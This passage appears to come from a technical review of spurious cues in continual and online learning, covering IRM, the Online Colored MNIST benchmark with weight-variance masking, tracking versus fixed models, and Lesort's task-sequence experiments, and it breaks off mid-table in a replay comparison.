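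Seeing some counterexamples may not be enough either. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time and colour 85%. The data come in equal parts from two environments, and two different worlds could have produced them. In the first world, shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour is right 85% of the time in both environments, while shape is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both worlds: both features are right in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The paper proves that such alternatives exist very generally.

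They also built both worlds as sets of coloured digits and tested several methods on images where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL uses an ordinarily trained model to guess the environments, and *learning from failures* gives extra weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
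|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each of the first three methods did well in one world and badly in the other. EIIL matched IRM when shape was stable, but only because its built-in assumption happened to be true there.

### Ways out

The order of a stream makes learning slower, but it can also help to identify a spurious cue. IRM succeeded in both worlds because it had a label for the environment of each image. A stream can provide similar information, since a learner can compare how well a cue predicts in different periods. Lin and colleagues name the time index as one possible substitute for environment labels. Shuffling the data without keeping the time index would destroy this information. The comparison only works if the cue's reliability has already changed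 during the stream and the core feature has covered a wide enough range. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that, without this coverage, every deterministic algorithm for linear classification can fail in some new environment.

Prior knowledge can also distinguish between the worlds. A designer who knows that the car parks depend on vehicle type can tell the system to ignore colour. Every learning algorithm also favours some solutions over others. Gradient training tends to favour the feature it learns fastest. If that feature is colour, this amounts to assuming world 2, which may be correct, but the stream contains no evidence for it.

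A third option is to intervene, for example by painting a car white and asking where it belongs. The intervention has to change the right thing, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt's *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows with a medical example. An AI system knows exactly how two treatments affect patients' blood pressure and outcomes. Then another drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Two causal models agree on all the earlier data from both treatments but differ on what happens now. In one, 80% of patients do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. In the other, 40% do well on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. The earlier data aren't enough to tell which model is right, because nobody had set blood pressure directly. They do limit treatment 1's advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points, and these limits tend to be narrower if the new blood pressure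 was already common in the earlier data.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally after each of a large set of interventions on that environment. Correlations alone are generally not enough to infer such a model. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it doesn't apply directly to most reinforcement learning.

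Finally, a learner that acts can explore and look for a white car, but this may be dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which assumes all mistakes are recoverable. They let the learner ask a mentor instead. In general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, both the regret and the rate of questions can go to zero.

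*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes a method that acts normally in states close to those where it earlier asked a relevant question, and asks for help in all others. Whether this guards against shortcuts depends largely on how the system measures closeness. If colour dominates the measure, a white car counts as close to the familiar white bikes, and the system sends it south without asking.

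## A controlled test in which a colour cue reverses in unseen states

If a cue's reliability varies during a stream, a learner might notice and stop using the cue before it fails. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, tested this with a benchmark called Online Colored MNIST. While the system learns, a colour cue varies in reliability but is right most of the time. The experimenters then freeze the system and test it in states where the cue is usually wrong.

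### The benchmark

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the IRM paper had already used a version with the digits coloured red and green. The target is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. As in that paper, a quarter of the targets are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on the digit is right at most 75% of the time. Colour indicates the target correctly 80% of the time in some states and 90% in others. The learner cannot see which kind of state it is in.

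The main version replaces images with 12 binary features, ten for the digit and two for the colour. The learner is a logistic regression with one weight per feature. Because the input already identifies the digit, the learner only has to learn which features to rely on.

At each step the digit has a 65% chance of staying the same. Otherwise it moves up by one to five places, wrapping from 9 to 0, so a digit lasts about three steps on average. The reliability of colour changes much less often, with a 0.01% chance per step of switching between 80% and 90%, or about 100 switches in a million steps. These are the same odds as for the camera driven between two kinds of district.

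For the test, Javed and colleagues freeze all weights and run the learner for 100,000 steps in states where the colour cue is right only 10% of the time. They call these states unseen and the others seen. The learner has only one action and can't choose where to go, so the benchmark tests whether it can detect a spurious cue in a given stream, not whether it can explore.

### What a learner should score

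The results can be calculated in advance. If a feature predicts the target correctly with probability p, its evidence in log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is ln 3 (about 1.10) for the digit. For colour, it is ln 4 (1.39) in the 80% states and ln 9 (2.20) in the 90% states. Digit and colour are independent given the target, so the best possible model adds their log-odds.

When digit and colour disagree, the best model always follows colour, because colour is the stronger evidence in both the 80% and the 90% states. The digit only affects how confident the model is. In the 80% states, for example, the odds are 12 to 1 when digit and colour agree, and 4 to 3 in favour of colour when they disagree. The best model therefore gives the same answers as a model that uses only colour. It is right 80% or 90% of the time in the seen states, averaging 85%, and 10% of the time in the unseen states. A model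 that ignores colour is right 75% of the time in both seen and unseen states.

Unlike in the example of the red cars and white bikes, even an ideal learner with unlimited data from the seen states would rely on colour here. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points for as long as the learner stays in those states.

### Why IRM needs sorted samples

IRM is the obvious candidate for this problem. It looks for a representation of the input for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once. The practical version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* minimizes

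Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here R_e(f) is the average loss of model f in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the model's scores. If the derivative isn't zero, the model could reduce its loss in that environment by becoming more or less confident.

A model that uses only colour and has learned from both kinds of state together gives scores of ±1.73, which corresponds to 85% confidence. It is overconfident in the 80% states, where the derivative is +0.087, and underconfident in the 90% states, where it is −0.087. The penalty squares these derivatives, giving 0.0075 in both. A model that uses only the digit is 75% confident and 75% correct in both kinds of state, so its penalty is zero. Because the colour model's penalty is so small, the penalty's weight λ has to be above about 19 before the digit model scores better. Javed and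 colleagues tried values from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

If a batch mixes samples from both kinds of state, the two derivatives cancel, so the penalty is zero for the colour model too. Training then favours the colour model because its loss is lower.

Computing the penalty from one sample at a time doesn't work either, because it mostly penalises confidence, whatever the model bases that confidence on. For the colour model, the derivative is −0.26 on a sample it gets right and +1.47 on one it gets wrong. The squared derivative averages 0.38, and the change in colour's reliability accounts for only 0.0075 of that. The digit model gets an average penalty of 0.23 even though it is perfectly stable.

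IRM therefore needs samples grouped by environment, with several environments in each update (though *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) adapts it to environments that arrive one after another). Javed and colleagues point out that this is impractical for an online learner when the relevant changes are far apart, as with the seasons. For one version of IRM, they sorted the samples by the hidden reliability of colour. They called this version Oracle IRM because the other methods didn't have this information.

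The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Seen states | Unseen states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM on the latest sample | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM with replay, 100,000 samples | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM with replay, 500,000 samples | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM with sorted samples | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Masking by weight variance | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Every result is within 0.03 points of the calculated values. Javed and colleagues tried learning rates and regularization strengths from 0.0000001 to 100 for ordinary online learning and for IRM on the latest sample. Every run either learned nothing, with about 50% accuracy, or relied on colour. The replay buffers didn't help because random batches from them mix the two kinds of state.

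This version of IRM can fail even when the samples are sorted. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found failures on variants of the coloured digits, most visibly when colour was the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. However, IRM did well in a similar case in experiments by Lin and colleagues.

### Detecting a spurious cue from its weight

The last method in the table, which matched Oracle IRM, uses the fact that an online learner keeps adjusting to recent data. The best weight for green is 1.39 in the 80% states and 2.20 in the 90% states, so the learner moves this weight towards its new best value after each switch. The best weights for the digits are about +1.10 or −1.10 in both kinds of state, so the learner's weights for them settle. A weight that keeps moving therefore suggests that its feature has an unstable relation to the target.

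To measure this, the learner keeps a running mean u_i and a running variance v_i of each weight w_i. It updates them only when feature i is present:

u_i ← α u_i + (1 − α) w_i

v_i ← β v_i + (1 − β)(w_i − u_i)(w_i − u_i′)

Here u_i′ is the mean before the update. With α = 0.999 and β = 0.9999, the mean reflects roughly the last 1,000 appearances of the feature and the variance roughly the last 10,000. Each colour appears in about half the steps, so its variance covers around 20,000 steps, which is twice the average time between switches.

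The learner also multiplies each feature by a mask between 0 and 1. The mask is σ(g_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−g_i)), and g_i starts at 0, so every feature begins at half strength. After 500,000 steps of ordinary learning, the learner starts adjusting the masks, once every 50,000 steps:

g_i ← g_i − (v_i − v̄) / Σ_j v_j²

where v̄ is the average variance of all the weights. Features with above-average variance become weaker and the others stronger. Suppose the two colour weights have a variance of 0.1 and the ten digit weights don't vary at all. The first adjustment then reduces the colour masks from 0.5 to 0.015 and raises the digit masks to 0.70. After that the learner mostly has to predict from the digit.

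The method needs no environment labels or stored samples. Javed and colleagues report that it wasn't sensitive to its settings, failing in 4 of the 36 combinations they tried, against 8 of 36 for Oracle IRM. The learning rate presumably still has to suit the stream. If it is too low, the colour weight hardly moves from its long-run average between switches, and if it is too high, all the weights change sharply with every sample.

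The masking rule has a weakness of its own, because it compares features only with each other. In a stream without any spurious features, all the variances would be small, but some would still be above average. If eleven features had a variance of 0.001 and one had 0.0011, a single adjustment would reduce the mask of that one to less than 0.1% of full strength. The paper's appendix describes a different rule, which lowers each g_i in proportion to its own variance and avoids this problem. (It also gives 5 million learning steps, where the main text gives 1 million.)

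### Why shuffling destroys the signal

Javed and colleagues also stored 500,000 samples in a replay buffer, trained on random draws from it, and computed the variance of the weights as before. The colour weights no longer stood out. The samples are the same, but shuffling them hides the changes in colour's reliability. Colour is right 85% of the time throughout the shuffled data, so its weight settles at ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73.

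The IRM paper makes the same point about MNIST itself. The digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling removed the information about which properties are stable from one writer to the next.

Replay therefore has a drawback that doesn't appear in the theory of learning from Markov chains, where breaking up the correlations between neighbouring samples only helps. Those correlations can be the only evidence that a spurious cue's reliability changes. A system could probably keep this evidence and still benefit from replay by training its main network with replay while a small linear model tracks the statistics of the live stream.

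Another option is to store the time with each sample. Lin and colleagues developed a method that uses such extra information to divide a dataset into environments. It searches for the division in which separate classifiers would most outperform a shared one, while training the representation to keep that advantage small. In their experiments, this worked about as well as IRM with the true environments. But it requires many passes through a stored dataset, whereas weight variance needs only two extra numbers per weight.

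### Learning from images

With images, the learner also has to find features that don't depend on colour. Javed and colleagues used 14-by-14-pixel images and a network that turns each image into 100 binary features, from which a linear model predicts the target. They made the change in colour's reliability larger, from 76% to 99%, because both their method and Oracle IRM then worked for a wider range of settings.

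They didn't train the features by gradient descent. Estimating the variance of a weight can take thousands to millions of steps, and a gradient would have to pass through all of them. Instead they used a random search called *perturbation with backtracking*:

- Change a tiny share of the network's weights, between 0.001% and 0.3%, to 0, +1 or −1.
- Let the linear model adapt to the new features.
- Keep the change if it improves the measure of interest, and undo it otherwise.

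The search alternates between two measures. Changes in the first layer must reduce the total variance of the linear model's weights, which steers the network away from unstable features. Changes in the second layer must reduce the loss, which steers the network towards informative features.

Running this search online would have been slow, so Javed and colleagues approximated it with a method they call a cheat. They drew one batch of images with colour 76% reliable and another with colour 99% reliable, fitted a linear model to each, and used the squared difference between the two sets of weights in place of the variance. This requires access to the hidden variable, which Oracle IRM also gets. Over 100 random changes, the substitute had a correlation of 0.91 with the true online variance.

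Accuracies are again in per cent. For IRM, the table shows the best two of 50 configurations.

| Method | Reliability of colour in seen states | Seen states | Unseen states |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, least reliance on colour | 76 or 99 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| IRM, highest average accuracy | 76 or 99 | 73.8 | 63.1 |
| Random search, offline variance | 76 or 99 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Random search, offline variance | Always 85 | 84.0 | 14.0 |

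In the third row, accuracy is almost the same in seen and unseen states, so the network had stopped relying on colour. Accuracy is below 75% because the network didn't recognize the digits perfectly. Javed and colleagues suspect that IRM could do as well with careful tuning, so the comparison doesn't mean much.

The correlation of 0.91 makes it plausible that the search would also work online, but nobody has shown this, and it might take very long. If judging one change took 100,000 steps, enough for about ten switches, a thousand changes would take 100 million steps. The experiment shows that the criterion can lead to good features when someone supplies the environments, but only in the version with ready-made features did a learner detect the cue by itself from a stream.

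### Stable cues that fail and good features that vary

The last row of the table comes from a control experiment. Javed and colleagues fixed the reliability of colour at 85% in all the seen states and ran the same search. The network kept the colour cue, as they had expected, and was right only 14% of the time in the unseen states. The method detects changes in the relation between colour and target, and if there is no change it keeps the cue, even though colour is the wrong kind of feature for recognizing digits.

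This follows from the paper's definition, under which feature f_i is spurious if the average target when the feature is present, E[y | f_i = 1], changes slowly as the learner moves through the world. A learner can check for this change from its own experience, but it can't check whether the relation also holds in unseen states, as the example of the two car parks showed. Javed and colleagues avoid calling stable features causal because a feature that has been stable so far may turn out to be spurious in a new part of the world.

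The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the handwriting is neat in some seen states and sloppy in others, so that the digit is right 90% of the time in the neat states and 60% in the sloppy ones. The best digit weight then varies by 1.79, from 2.20 to 0.41, while the colour weight varies by only 0.81. The masking rule would gradually weaken the digits and strengthen colour, even though only colour's relationship to the label reverses in the unseen states. IRM would have the same difficulty, because no single digit model could be correctly calibrated in both kinds of state. Checking for changes in a weight's sign instead of its size wouldn't help, because the colour weight keeps the same sign in all the seen states.

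Checking for varying weights can therefore flag a reliable feature or miss a spurious one. It works in the benchmark because the designers varied how colour relates to the label and kept the digit's relation to the label constant.

No later work appears to have tested weight variance as a detector, so it isn't known how often these errors would occur in realistic streams. In *Continual Causality*, Mundt, Cooper and colleagues (2023) count the paper among only a few attempts to connect causal methods with continual learning. The closest later method, in *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), is for language-model agents that store and retrieve past experiences. It examines the numerical representations of these memories and treats directions that vary more between steps than within them as non-causal. Like the weight-variance method, it takes instability over time as a sign of spuriousness, but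 it measures stored representations rather than a learner's weights, so its results don't show whether weight variance works.

### The case for tracking

So far the aim has been a model that works in every state without further learning. The alternative is tracking, which here means relearning what colour indicates after each change. Tracking is useful in a changing world, but *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that it can also beat every converging algorithm in a world whose rules never change.

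The simplest example is a ring of 20 states, half in a black region and half in a white one. A learner moves at random and has to predict the colour of its region, which it sees only when it looks up. It has a single adjustable weight and isn't given its position. The best fixed prediction is a 50% chance of black, with an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. But if the learner saw black a moment ago, it is probably still in the black region. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, reports that a learner with a large step size reduced the loss to 0.10 when it looked up on 80% of the steps, and to 0.45 when it looked up on 20%.

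The second example is Go on a 5-by-5 board. One program learned a fixed way of evaluating positions from 250,000 games against itself. The other started each game untrained and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. Both used the same limited set of features to describe the board. The program that kept relearning won 62.5% of the games with the simplest features and 86.5% with the most detailed ones, and it used less than half the computing time. A black stone in the centre is usually good, but in some positions a corner move wins, and a program that learns about the current position can find that move.

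Both examples involve learners that can't represent everything about their world. Khurram Javed, who co-wrote the paper with the colour benchmark, has since argued that this is normal. His *big world hypothesis*, as summarized by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents that are part of the world they learn about. On this view, a good agent keeps adapting rather than settling on a final solution.

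### When relearning pays off

On the colour benchmark, a model that relies on colour and has stopped learning has an accuracy of (85 − 75r)%, where r is the share of its time spent in unseen states. This falls below the 75% of a colour-blind model once r exceeds 10/75, or about 13%.

If the learner keeps updating, it can discover that colour now means the opposite and reach 90% in the unseen states, which is better than the colour-blind model ever does. Suppose it takes n steps to relearn, during which it is right 10% of the time. After t steps in the unseen states it has more correct answers than the colour-blind model if

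0.1n + 0.9(t − n) > 0.75t

which gives t > 5.3n. When it returns to the seen states, it has to relearn again. Its reversed rule is right only 15% of the time there, and the return pays off after 7n steps. If the learner alternates between the two kinds of state and always stays equally long, each stay has to last more than 6n steps.

The learner may actually make fewer errors, since its accuracy doesn't have to jump straight from 10% to 90%. As the colour weight changes sign, it is for a time smaller in magnitude than the digit weight. During that time the digit determines the prediction, and the learner is right 75% of the time.

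Whether tracking the cue works better than ignoring it therefore depends on how fast the learner adapts and how often the cue reverses. The slow single-weight model from earlier, which needed 693 examples to switch colour codes, would overtake the colour-blind one after about 3,700 steps. That example had no label noise, but when labels are noisy, a fast learner also reacts to random errors, which limits how far it can reduce n.

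The published result depends heavily on the decision to freeze the learner during the 100,000-step test in the unseen states. If learning had continued, an ordinary online learner that relearned in fewer than 18,750 steps would have beaten the colour-blind model, reversing the ranking in the first table. The frozen test measures what a learner has learned before it enters the unseen states, not how well a continual learner would do if it stayed there.

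In the seen states, by contrast, tracking brings almost no benefit. The learner can adjust its confidence when the reliability of colour switches between 80% and 90%, but this reduces the average loss by only about 2% and doesn't change its answers.

### Combining stable and changing features

A learner has options besides ignoring colour or trusting it. Koop describes a Go program by David Silver that combines a long-term evaluation, learned over many games, with a short-term one that it relearns during each game. Against the weakest level of the program GnuGo on a 9 by 9 board, Silver's program won 5% of games with the long-term evaluation alone, 18% with the short-term one alone and 32% with both.

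*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) applies a similar idea to spurious cues. Its method first trains a stable model on several labelled environments. In a new environment, it uses this model's predictions in place of the missing labels to learn how the unstable feature relates to the label there. This works even though the stable model makes many mistakes.

Suppose the digit rule is right 75% of the time and colour has reversed, so that a green digit has target 1 in only 10% of cases. For green digits, the digit rule predicts target 1 with probability

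0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

The learner can observe this 30% without knowing any correct answers. Since it knows how often the digit rule is wrong, it can correct for the mistakes:

(0.30 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10

This is the true share. The learner can now use colour the right way round and reach 90%.

In an experiment with artificial data, the unstable feature predicted the correct label 95% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Test accuracy was 9.9% with ordinary training, 74.9% with IRM and 89.2% with the new method. On coloured digits, the new method reached 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained with labels from the test environment.

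The stable and unstable features have to be independent once the target is known, at least for the proof. The learner also needs to have found a stable model, which usually requires environment labels, and to know how reliable that model is. Masking by weight variance could perhaps supply a stable model in an online setting, but then it would make sense to keep the masked features and relearn their meaning rather than discard them.

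### Outcomes that a learner must predict in advance

Relearning works only if the learner survives its mistakes. Javed and colleagues give the example of an agent at a cliff, which should decide against jumping without ever having tried it. It therefore has to predict the result of the fall from other experience. The first n steps in the calculation above are mostly errors, and an agent that falls off a cliff on the first step never reaches the later steps, where relearning helps. The correction without labels doesn't help either, because it needs a collection of samples from the new environment.

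In less extreme cases, the choice depends on how harmful an error is. Ignoring colour leads to 10 extra mistakes per 100 steps in the seen states, or 100,000 over a million steps. Suppose the learner then visits the unseen states for 693 steps and takes the whole visit to relearn. A model that ignores colour would make about 450 fewer mistakes during that visit. Ignoring colour is therefore better only if a mistake in the unseen states is at least 220 times as harmful as one in the seen states. A difference that large seems unlikely for a recommendation system but is easily reached for a robot near a cliff.

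Weight variance protects the robot only if the misleading cue's reliability has already varied in safe states. If colour had been right 85% of the time in every state the robot had visited, its colour weight would have been steady, and the robot would still have relied on colour at the edge of the cliff.

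## Task sequences in which each task has its own misleading cue

The colour benchmark used a single cue throughout the stream and varied only its reliability. Many continual learning experiments instead use a sequence of tasks, each of which can have its own cue. Lesort studied two kinds of sequence. In one, each task added squares in new colours to the same photographs. In the other, each task introduced new classes, and Lesort added no cues.

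### Features that work within one task

Lesort calls a feature discriminative for a class if it correlates much more strongly with that class than with any other class in the data. This gives four kinds of feature:

- A *good feature* is discriminative in both the training data and the test data.
- A *spurious feature* is discriminative in the training data but not in the test data.
- A *local feature* is discriminative in the current task, and the learner doesn't yet know about the rest.
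- A *local spurious feature* is discriminative in the current task but not in the whole sequence, because some class in the sequence correlates with it about as strongly or more.

*Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives the example of a task with blue cars and yellow bikes, followed by one with yellow cars and blue bikes. Colour perfectly distinguishes cars from bikes within each task but is useless when the two tasks are combined. The test data can have the same mix of colours as the full training data, so the problem comes only from training on the tasks one at a time.

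The definition also covers a milder case. If a later task adds red fire engines, red becomes a local spurious feature for cars, although it still distinguishes red cars from white bikes. Lesort points out that a learner can't simply ignore such a feature, because it may need the feature for other classes.

### Ten tasks with coloured squares

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Lesort merged the categories into two classes: means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and other animals (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). Lesort then added a square of 2 by 2 pixels at a random place in each training image, with one colour for each class. All ten tasks used the same photographs, but each task had two new colours. The test images had no squares.

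After one task, a network was almost perfect on images with squares and close to chance on images without them. Its accuracy was very unstable over the ten tasks. Because networks sometimes learned to recognize the photographs and then lost the ability, Lesort averaged test accuracy over the sequence. Every method averaged below 70%, while a network trained without squares reached 96.73%.

The simplest method was *fine-tuning*, which trains on one task after another with no protection against forgetting. Lesort compared it with replay, using 100 stored images per class, and with continual versions of five methods meant to find invariant features. Most of these need several environments at once, so the stored images from earlier tasks served as the other environments. Three of the five did better than replay and fine-tuning:

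- *GroupDRO* gives extra weight to the environment with the highest loss.
- *Spectral decoupling* penalizes large outputs, as described earlier.
- *IB-ERM* limits how much information the network's features carry.

IRM did poorly, as did IB-IRM, which combines it with the same limit on information.

IRM may have failed because the squares in different tasks don't conflict. A model that memorised 20 colours, ten for each class, would classify every training image in every task correctly, unless a colour happened to recur with the other class. That rule is as invariant across tasks as one based on the photographs, so IRM's penalty doesn't favour the photographs. Spectral decoupling doesn't require differences between environments, because it counters gradient starvation instead.

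Lesort also put squares on only 25%, 50% or 75% of the images. At these levels, fine-tuning and replay did best. Lesort argues that forgetting mattered little because every task contained everything needed to recognize the photographs. The squares also did less harm, possibly because of the logistic factor from the theory of gradient starvation. A model that has learned only the squares has a margin of 0 on images without one, so these images keep their full gradient. With squares on 75% of the images, the average gradient for the photographs therefore stays at a quarter of its starting value or more, whereas it can shrink towards zero when every image has a square.

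Each invariance method got about 100 tuning runs, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain why these methods performed worse. But Lesort tuned them with five tasks available at once, and the resulting settings may not suit tasks learned in sequence. Results also changed little when each task was limited to some of the original ten categories, with squares on 75% of the images.

Pretraining on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, improved the results greatly. Features learned from clean photographs respond little to small squares. Such pretraining requires a trusted source of data, and Lesort doubts that it would work as easily with more complex cues. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal values during training, made no difference.

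*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* tested a cue that was imperfect in every task. The learner was trained on coloured digits like those in the IRM paper, one environment after another, and then tested with the colours reversed. EWC, replay and other standard continual methods scored below 25%. The paper's own methods keep a probability distribution over the network's weights and penalize changes to it from one environment to the next. The best of them reached 46% after two environments and 31% after ten. These scores indicate less reliance on colour, but they are still worse than guessing and far below the 75% that a rule based on the digit can reach.

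### A drop in accuracy without forgetting

For the experiment with new classes, Lesort split each of four image collections (CIFAR-10 and collections of birds, flowers and pets) into five tasks with different classes. Frozen networks pretrained on other photographs supplied the features. For each task, Lesort trained only a *head*, the set of output weights for that task's classes. Each head was then frozen too, so the system couldn't forget earlier tasks.

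Lesort then tested the same weights in two ways. The system did well when it only had to choose among the classes of the right task, but its accuracy dropped considerably when it had to choose among the classes of all five tasks.

Part of the drop is unavoidable because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. Lesort estimated this part with a nearest-mean classifier, which stores each class's average feature vector and picks the class whose average is closest. This classifier doesn't select features, and its accuracy dropped much less.

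Another possible cause is that some heads produce larger scores than others. A linear head gives class i the score

o_i = ‖z‖ ‖A_i‖ cos(z, A_i) + b_i

where z is the image's feature vector, A_i the weight vector of the class and b_i a constant. A class with a long weight vector or a large constant can win for that reason alone. The weight-normalization layer from Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual Learning in Deep Networks*, removes both and keeps only ‖z‖ cos(z, A_i). The drop was about the same as with ordinary heads. Having ruled out these two causes, Lesort concludes that the heads had selected local spurious features.

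### Spurious features or missing comparisons

The controls don't rule out another explanation. In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024), Khademi Nori and Kim show that a classifier for N classes amounts to N(N−1)/2 classifiers for pairs of classes. When CIFAR-10 is split into five tasks, training within tasks covers only 5 of the 45 pairs. The system never learned the other 40, so it couldn't have forgotten them. Khademi Nori and Kim call this *task confusion*.

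Task confusion can occur even if every head uses good features. Suppose one head separates cats from dogs by ear shape, and another separates cars from trucks by size. For a photograph of a cat, the animal head gives 3 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", and the vehicle head gives 5 for both of its classes, so the system answers "car" or "truck". Training didn't correct this because the vehicle head was never trained on cats, and adding the same amount to both of its scores doesn't change its loss. The amount can depend on the image, so weight normalization doesn't remove the problem.

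Both explanations predict the nearest-mean classifier's small drop, so that result can't be used to choose between them. The classifier selects no features, but it also describes each class separately, so it doesn't need to compare classes during training. Khademi Nori and Kim prove that *generative* models, which learn what each class looks like, can avoid task confusion, and a nearest-mean classifier is a very simple generative model.

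By Lesort's definition, ear shape is a local spurious feature if it doesn't separate cats from every other class. A system misled by swapped colours has to stop using colour, but the cat-and-dog system should keep using ear shape and learn other features too.

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues came closer to separating features from comparisons in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021). They trained two networks with replay on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. The first learned its features by comparing all classes seen so far, and the second by comparing only classes within each task. They then gave both networks an output layer trained on stored images from all the classes. With 20 stored images per class, the first network reached 40.6% accuracy and the second 34.8%. With the largest memory, they reached 66.8% and 56.6%. Features learned only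 within tasks therefore lack something that a better output layer can't supply. With only five stored images per class, however, the first network's advantage disappeared (19.1% against 20.1%).

These networks could change their features, while Lesort's were frozen. In *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann fitted a new linear classifier to a network's frozen features and found that it often did much better on old tasks than the network's own output layer. When each task had its own head, the average features of classes from different tasks had no consistent lengths or angles relative to each other. This happened on ordinary image collections without planted cues.

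Lesort's experiment therefore shows that accuracy can drop without forgetting, but not how much of the drop comes from misleading features, because missing comparisons could also lower accuracy.

### Useful forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting subtracts a model's current accuracy on an old task from its best earlier accuracy. When new tasks add classes, this measure also counts as forgetting the accuracy lost because the model has more possible answers to choose from. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues proposed measuring accuracy on a fixed set of classes instead, and found that forgetting was not the main cause of the decline in accuracy.

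Some forgetting is also useful. If a network solved its first task by colour, it may have to get worse at that task for a while before it finds a better solution. Lesort therefore objects to methods that treat every increase in the loss on old tasks as harmful. Under these methods, two examples often count as interfering if the dot product of their gradients is negative. By this definition, the white cars and red bikes interfere with the red cars and white bikes. With colour values of ±5 and shape values of ±1, the old vehicles push the colour and shape weights in the direction (5, 1) and the new ones push them in the direction (−5, 1), so the dot product is −24.

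In this simple model, however, protecting the old answers helps. Removing the part of the new update that would worsen the old answers leaves (−0.38, 1.92), which mostly increases the shape weight. Only shape can improve the new answers without worsening the old ones. EWC protects the weights instead, so it resists the necessary reduction in the colour weight. In a deep network that hasn't yet learned to detect shape, protecting the old answers could also hinder learning, as Lesort fears.

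Freezing has a similar drawback. In *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that freeze their old feature extractors and add a new one for each task. Gradient starvation can make an extractor miss useful features, and it can't learn them once it is frozen. On a collection of bird photographs, one such system misclassified old species as new ones more often when the two looked alike. They reduced these errors with a penalty that pushes the new extractor towards features whose replacement would change the answer. The problem here is that the extractor misses useful features, which doesn't necessarily mean it has learned misleading ones.

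Direct evidence that protection preserves a shortcut is weak. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, trained networks on eight groups of CIFAR-100 categories and then on four more, two of which had a magenta patch on every image. The patch appeared only in the later phase, so the experiment couldn't test whether a shortcut from the earlier phase persisted. Both groups had the same patch, so it couldn't be used to distinguish one from the other. The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether the continual learners did better or worse than a network trained from scratch.

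### When replay helps

Lesort calls replay an excellent solution to local spurious features, but in experiments by Javed and colleagues, shuffling hid the evidence that colour was spurious. Both can be right because they concern different cues. The table shows how often each cue is right when it is present.

| Example | In separate periods | In mixed data | Does mixing expose the cue? | Does its reliability change over time? |
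|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and bikes that swap colours | 100%, then 0% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Javed's coloured digits | 80% or 90% | 85% | No | Yes |
| New coloured squares in each task | 100% | 100% | No | No |

Mixing removes the reason to use a cue if the best model for the mixed data doesn't need it. Swapped colours cancel out, so only shape remains useful. With the coloured digits, colour is still the better predictor after mixing, so the learner has to compare periods, for example by storing the time with each sample. Comparing periods wouldn't help with the coloured squares, where the cue is always right.

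No later work appears to have repeated either of Lesort's experiments, but Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, tested the claim about replay directly. Each computer-generated image shows four objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if these include a sphere and a small cube. In the first of three successive tasks, a blue object also appears in every "yes" image and in none of the "no" images. The cue is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

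There are two versions. In the *disjoint* version, each cue appears only in its own task. In the *strict* version, cues can also appear in other tasks, including in those tasks' "no" images. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a standard image network on images where the cues carry no information.

| Training | Disjoint | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no remedy | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 47.7 | 50.0 |
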